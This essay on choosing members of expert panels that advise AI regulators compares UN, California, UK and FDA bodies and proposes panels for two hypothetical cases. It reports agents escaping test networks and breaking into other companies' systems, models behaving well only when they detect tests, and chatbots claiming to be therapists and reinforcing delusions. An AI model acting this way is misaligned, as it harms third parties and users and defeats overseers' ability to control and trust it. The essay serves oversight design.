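The UN's scientific panel on AI brings more kinds of people together in one body. The UN General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists mostly computer scientists and engineers, but one co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. Other members include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the children's rights scholar Sonia Livingstone, and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician. The limit on affiliations applies only within the panel, and the other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel.

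California's group has the opposite gap. In September 2026, after AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. They were to include a "kill switch", an emergency shut-off for frontier models, which had been part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. Within days the governor had named four advisers:

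- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and trained in law and economics
- Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a political philosopher who advised the US AI Safety Institute

*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the proposals the four advisers were to consider, including placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. The group is well suited to deciding whom inspectors should answer to. Whether anyone can reliably shut down a frontier model is mostly a technical question, and none of the four has made a career of building such models. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom released a wide-ranging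 set of AI policy recommendations on 18 November, eight weeks after naming the group.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, launched a commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025 and consulted a wider range of people than it appointed. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* names 12 members, including practising doctors, a professor of machine learning and a legal scholar. None sits as a patient or lay member, though the deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is England's Patient Safety Commissioner as well as a doctor. National Voices, a coalition of charities, represented patients in one of the working groups. The MHRA put Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Palantir in another, with 27 other organisations, none of them a patients' group.

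The commission also gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and its research partner held workshops with 78 members of the public, who made accuracy their top priority and wanted human oversight. In September 2026 the commission recommended that new AI models start with restricted permission, like learner drivers, and get fuller permission after performing safely under supervision. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents this as a response to what the public had said, but doctors and companies may well have wanted something similar.

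Separate consultations can keep people from correcting each other. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 17 service users and 16 regulators, held alongside the commission's work. The organisers left out professionals who use AI because the commission was consulting them elsewhere. Some participants worried about AI on wards for people detained under mental health law, where staff often don't ask patients about small decisions even now. A psychiatric nurse could have explained how those decisions are made and which of them software might take over.

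### The FDA's meeting on AI therapists

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed AI that treats or diagnoses mental illness. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused therapy.

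Members thought such a chatbot could reach people who have no therapist. But according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they feared that it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or make people dependent on it. They wanted trials to count the signs of danger it missed and to compare it with something better than a waiting list. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that a doctor should first look for physical causes of the symptoms and agree on a plan with the patient in case they get worse. Members were much more worried about selling the device without a prescription, and they wanted child psychiatrists to help develop and evaluate any version for people under 22.

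People who knew about clinical work asked some of the most useful questions. One member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop a company from using too few staff for human oversight while still meeting the rule that requires it. Brooke Trainum, who works on practice policy for a professional association, pointed out that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts, as nurses do with infusion pumps. A model could pass every test of whether it raises an alert, and a patient could still go without help because staff ignored the alert.

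The committee did not consider general-purpose chatbots, although speakers told it that many people already use them for emotional support. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a well-being chatbot, argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. NCPS, a British professional body for counsellors, made a similar point to the UK commission, asking regulators to consider how people use these products and not just how they are labelled. Zuckerman and NCPS have the better argument for any product that people talk to about their feelings every night, whatever its maker intended.

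People who run or work for companies gave at least six of the 16 presentations in the public hearing. One speaker was the mother of a child with a gaming addiction, and another led a group for young people with chronic illness. In the FDA's summary, no speaker described having turned to a chatbot while suicidal.

### From the decision to the seats

The following procedure begins with a single decision about a single product, which none of these bodies did. It combines practices from medicines, aviation, nuclear power and research ethics with the evidence on expertise. No regulator has adopted or tested it as a whole.

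1. Write down the decision and the questions that someone has to answer before making it.
2. Match each question to the kind of knowledge that would help to answer it.
3. Create seats for that knowledge, and publish the criteria before considering any names.
4. Screen candidates for competence and conflicts of interest, then check the balance of the whole group.
5. Settle what the panel may see, how long members serve and what happens to their advice.

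Members then give estimates only on the factual questions they know about, and the panel publishes those estimates. Everyone votes on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This adapts Collins and Evans's division of a decision into technical and political parts.

Both cases below are imaginary, and each panel has 11 voting members to make them easy to compare.

### A companion chatbot for people at risk of self-harm

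Suppose a company sells adults a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner. The company currently tries to turn away users who seem likely to harm themselves. It asks the regulator for permission to let the chatbot keep talking to them, arguing that many have nobody else to talk to.

| Question | Knowledge that helps | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| What do people at risk use the chatbot for, and what do they hide from it? | Having been suicidal and used a chatbot; answering crisis calls | Two people with that experience, one crisis-line worker |
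| Does it recognise danger and respond safely, even late in a long conversation? | Treating suicidal patients; testing language models | Two clinicians, one model tester |
| Do its alerts and referrals get people to human help? | Human factors | One human-factors specialist |
| Do users do better or worse over several months than similar people without it? | Clinical trials | One trial statistician |
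| Could a software update undo the safeguards? | Building language models | One engineer |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable, given what other help is available? | Ethics; an outsider's judgement; living with the risk | One ethicist, one lay member, and everyone above |

Only the model tester and the engineer are technical experts in the system. A simple calculation suggests why the others matter so much. Suppose 1,000 users are in serious danger during a month. The chatbot recognises 90% of them and offers to connect them to a crisis line, 40% of those accept, and 80% of those who accept get through to someone. The number who reach a person is

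1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 288

If engineers raised the recognition rate from 90% to 95%, another 16 people would get through, compared with another 144 if better wording and timing raised acceptance from 40% to 60%. These figures are invented, but a panel of engineers could easily spend most of its time on recognition because they can measure it in a laboratory. Crisis-line workers and people who have been suicidal may know why someone refuses the offer. A user might fear, for example, that the chatbot will call the police.

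The two members who have been suicidal should have had different experiences with chatbots. If a chatbot helped one of them through a bad night and the other became more isolated after months of using one, the panel will hear both sides of the trade-off. Bereaved relatives should be able to give evidence too. The two clinicians should differ in approach, since psychiatrists can disagree sharply about what a good reply looks like.

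**Screening.** Before appointment, the clinicians would rate a set of conversations that other clinicians had already rated, and explain their approach. Large unexplained inconsistencies would count against a candidate, but an unusual view of therapy would not. For the members who have been suicidal, the regulator should check that they have the relevant experience, not test their knowledge of machine learning. It should also offer them support, because reading these conversations could be distressing. Charities could nominate candidates if the charities disclose any money they receive from AI companies. Nobody who has shares in, or a contract with, the company or a competitor should vote.

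Every panel member should be able to use the chatbot and read anonymised conversations from users who consented. The regulator should select these conversations at random, since the company would be tempted to pick ones that went well. The panel also needs the trial results, and someone should ask whether the trial tested the chatbot as the company plans to run it. In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, staff checked all the messages and stepped in when necessary. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told the FDA committee that symptoms had improved strongly. That is evidence for a chatbot monitored by staff, so a company that plans to remove the staff needs a new trial.

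**Term and power.** Companies update chatbots often, so this should be a standing panel. Members would serve three-year terms, with a third replaced each year. They would review any update that changes how the chatbot responds to people in danger. Before deciding, the regulator would publish the panel's advice and its own reply, with reasons. It would also have to say what would make it withdraw permission.

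A cautious panel might recommend a restricted start, as the British commission did for new AI models. The company could first serve adults at low risk, with clinicians reviewing conversations, and expand to people at higher risk only if the results were good. The panel would also have to consider the harm from refusing, because people whom the company turns away may go to a general-purpose chatbot with weaker safeguards, where nobody will track what happens to them.

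### A frontier model whose agents left the test environment

In the other case, a developer is testing a new frontier model as a group of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escape the test's closed network and break into another company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026. The developer says it has closed the gap that let them out and asks the regulator to let it release the model.

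| Question | Knowledge that helps | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did they get out? | Computer forensics and network security | Two security specialists |
| Would the model do something similar elsewhere? | Training and testing frontier models | Three model researchers |
| Would the people monitoring it notice in time, and could they stop it? | Human factors in control rooms | One human-factors specialist |
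| Why did the developer's own checks fail? | Investigating accidents in aviation or nuclear power | One accident investigator |
| What could the same behaviour damage after release? | Running computer systems for hospitals, banks or power companies | Two operators |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable, and who would bear it? | Ethics; an outsider's judgement | One ethicist, one lay member, and everyone above |

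Five of this panel's 11 members are technical experts because this decision depends much more on the model itself. They should come from more than one school of thought. In its brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN panel blamed both poor cybersecurity and the way developers train agents, and researchers can reasonably disagree about which matters more. Fixing the test network might be enough if its poor design was the main cause, but a model that tends to get around obstacles in general may do the same on a customer's network.

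Repeating the test will settle less than the developer might hope. Suppose the developer runs it n times after the repair and the agents never get out. With 95% confidence, the true rate of escapes could still be as high as about

3 / n

A model that never escapes in 3,000 test runs could still escape once in every 1,000 runs. If customers then start a million similar tasks a day, that could mean up to 1,000 incidents. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way outside testing. The model researchers have to judge those assumptions. The operators can say what one incident would do to a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

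Operators would also be useful if California or another government required a kill switch. An engineer can tell the panel how quickly a developer could shut the model down. A hospital's computer manager knows which services would stop if the model did, how long staff could work on paper, and therefore how reluctant people would be to use the switch.

One lay member can't represent everyone a dangerous release might harm. The regulator could hold yearly workshops with randomly chosen members of the public, on questions such as how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and give the panel the results. The British workshops suggest that people can discuss such questions of principle in a few sessions, though the participants were discussing healthcare, which is more familiar to them than runaway agents.

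To screen candidates, the regulator would use Cooke's method to score the technical candidates' predictions of safety test results for earlier models. The accident investigator and the human-factors specialist would explain how they would study a past incident, such as the MCAS failures. Current employees and shareholders of AI developers could give evidence but not vote. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation is worth copying, and it should also apply to major funders, because two researchers at different institutes may depend on the same donor.

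**Evidence.** The incident logs may contain trade secrets and instructions that would help a criminal, so only three members would read them in full, at a secure site. One should be the accident investigator or the human-factors specialist, since a security specialist might not notice that an employee had dismissed an alert. The three would write an account of the logs for the other eight members, who could question them and the developer.

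**Term and power.** A regulator can't spend months recruiting advisers after an incident, so it should keep a pool of screened people on two-year terms and form a panel from it within a week. The panel would meet again one month and three months after any release to compare its predictions with what happened. It would not have a veto, because the regulator has to answer for the decision. But a majority of the panel could delay release for up to 30 days at a time until the developer produced missing evidence or repeated a test. The regulator would need to publish its reasons before ending a delay.

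### Why the two panels differ

| | Companion chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest thing to find out | How people in danger behave with it | How the model behaves outside tests |
| People exposed to the risk | Users and those close to them | Almost everyone, including people who never use it |
| Technical experts | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Voice for exposed people | Two seats, plus witnesses | Operators, one lay member and yearly public workshops |
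| Test of competence | Rating conversations that others have rated | Predicting the results of past safety tests |
| Access to evidence | The same for all members | Full logs for three members, a written account for the rest |
| Term | Three years on a standing panel | Two years in a pool, called when needed |
| Power | Published advice and a reasoned reply | The same, plus a power to delay release |

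The difference in power depends on how easily a regulator can correct a mistake. If a chatbot starts to harm people at risk, the regulator can order the company to turn them away again, though it can't undo the harm already done. Thousands of businesses may be using a frontier model within weeks of its release, and if the developer has let people download it, nobody can recall it. A regulator that feared a sudden increase in deaths could reasonably give the chatbot panel the power to delay too.

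The two decisions can also affect each other. Many companion chatbots run on general-purpose models, so releasing a new frontier model may suddenly change how a chatbot treats people in danger. The chatbot panel should hear of such a change in advance, and its engineer is the member most likely to ask about it.

### Speed, secrecy and hidden behaviour

The EU's experience supports the objection that AI changes too fast for careful appointments. Applications for the Scientific Panel closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. ECNL complains that a similar wait for the Advisory Forum left outsiders without a structured say in new guidelines on high-risk AI.

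But appointments don't have to take that long. The UN closed its call for candidates on 31 October 2025 and appointed its panel the following February, though it had thousands of applications to consider. California was faster, but an official who picks four people in a few days has little chance to look beyond familiar names. A pool recruited in advance lets officials take time over the search and still respond quickly. The EU already keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants, though it uses the list to replace members who leave. Its AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks, but it can postpone that deadline by asking for more information.

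Some advisers' knowledge also goes out of date faster than others'. What someone learned by testing AI models in 2024 may no longer apply, but people's reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts probably haven't changed much since then. The regulator could therefore give technical members shorter terms than the crisis-line worker.

Another objection is that companies can't show confidential evidence to outsiders. The EU's rules for its Scientific Panel suggest that this is a poor reason to exclude non-technical advisers in particular, since they could follow those rules as well as technical advisers can. All members sign the same confidentiality declaration, and only the people working on a task, usually a leader and two contributors, may see a company's documents.

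Secrecy is more of a problem for representative members, because someone who speaks for hospital patients or a trade union can't consult them about a confidential document. That is one reason to choose the operators on the frontier panel for what they know, and to find out what the public thinks before an incident. Secrecy also gives the three readers considerable power over the other eight members, who have to trust their account. If the readers disagree about what the logs show, they should write separate accounts.

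The hardest objection to answer is that people who aren't engineers can't assess a model's hidden behaviour. If a model behaves well in tests because it can tell that they are tests, a nurse or an ethicist has no special way to find out, so they should leave that estimate to model researchers. But they can help assess behaviour that shows in a conversation. At the FDA hearing, a psychology professor and a postdoctoral researcher presented evidence that chatbots had claimed to be licensed therapists and reinforced users' delusions. Finding that out took skill at asking the right questions and recognising dangerous answers, but no access to the model's internals.

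Model researchers can't always detect hidden behaviour either. Suppose the three researchers on the frontier panel put the chance that the model is hiding something serious at 1%, 5% and 30%. The other members can ask what evidence would narrow that range and whether the developer could produce it within a month. If the developer can't, the panel still has to decide whether to release the model despite that uncertainty. A researcher who says 1% may think the benefits are worth the risk, and a hospital's computer manager may not, which is why both have a vote.
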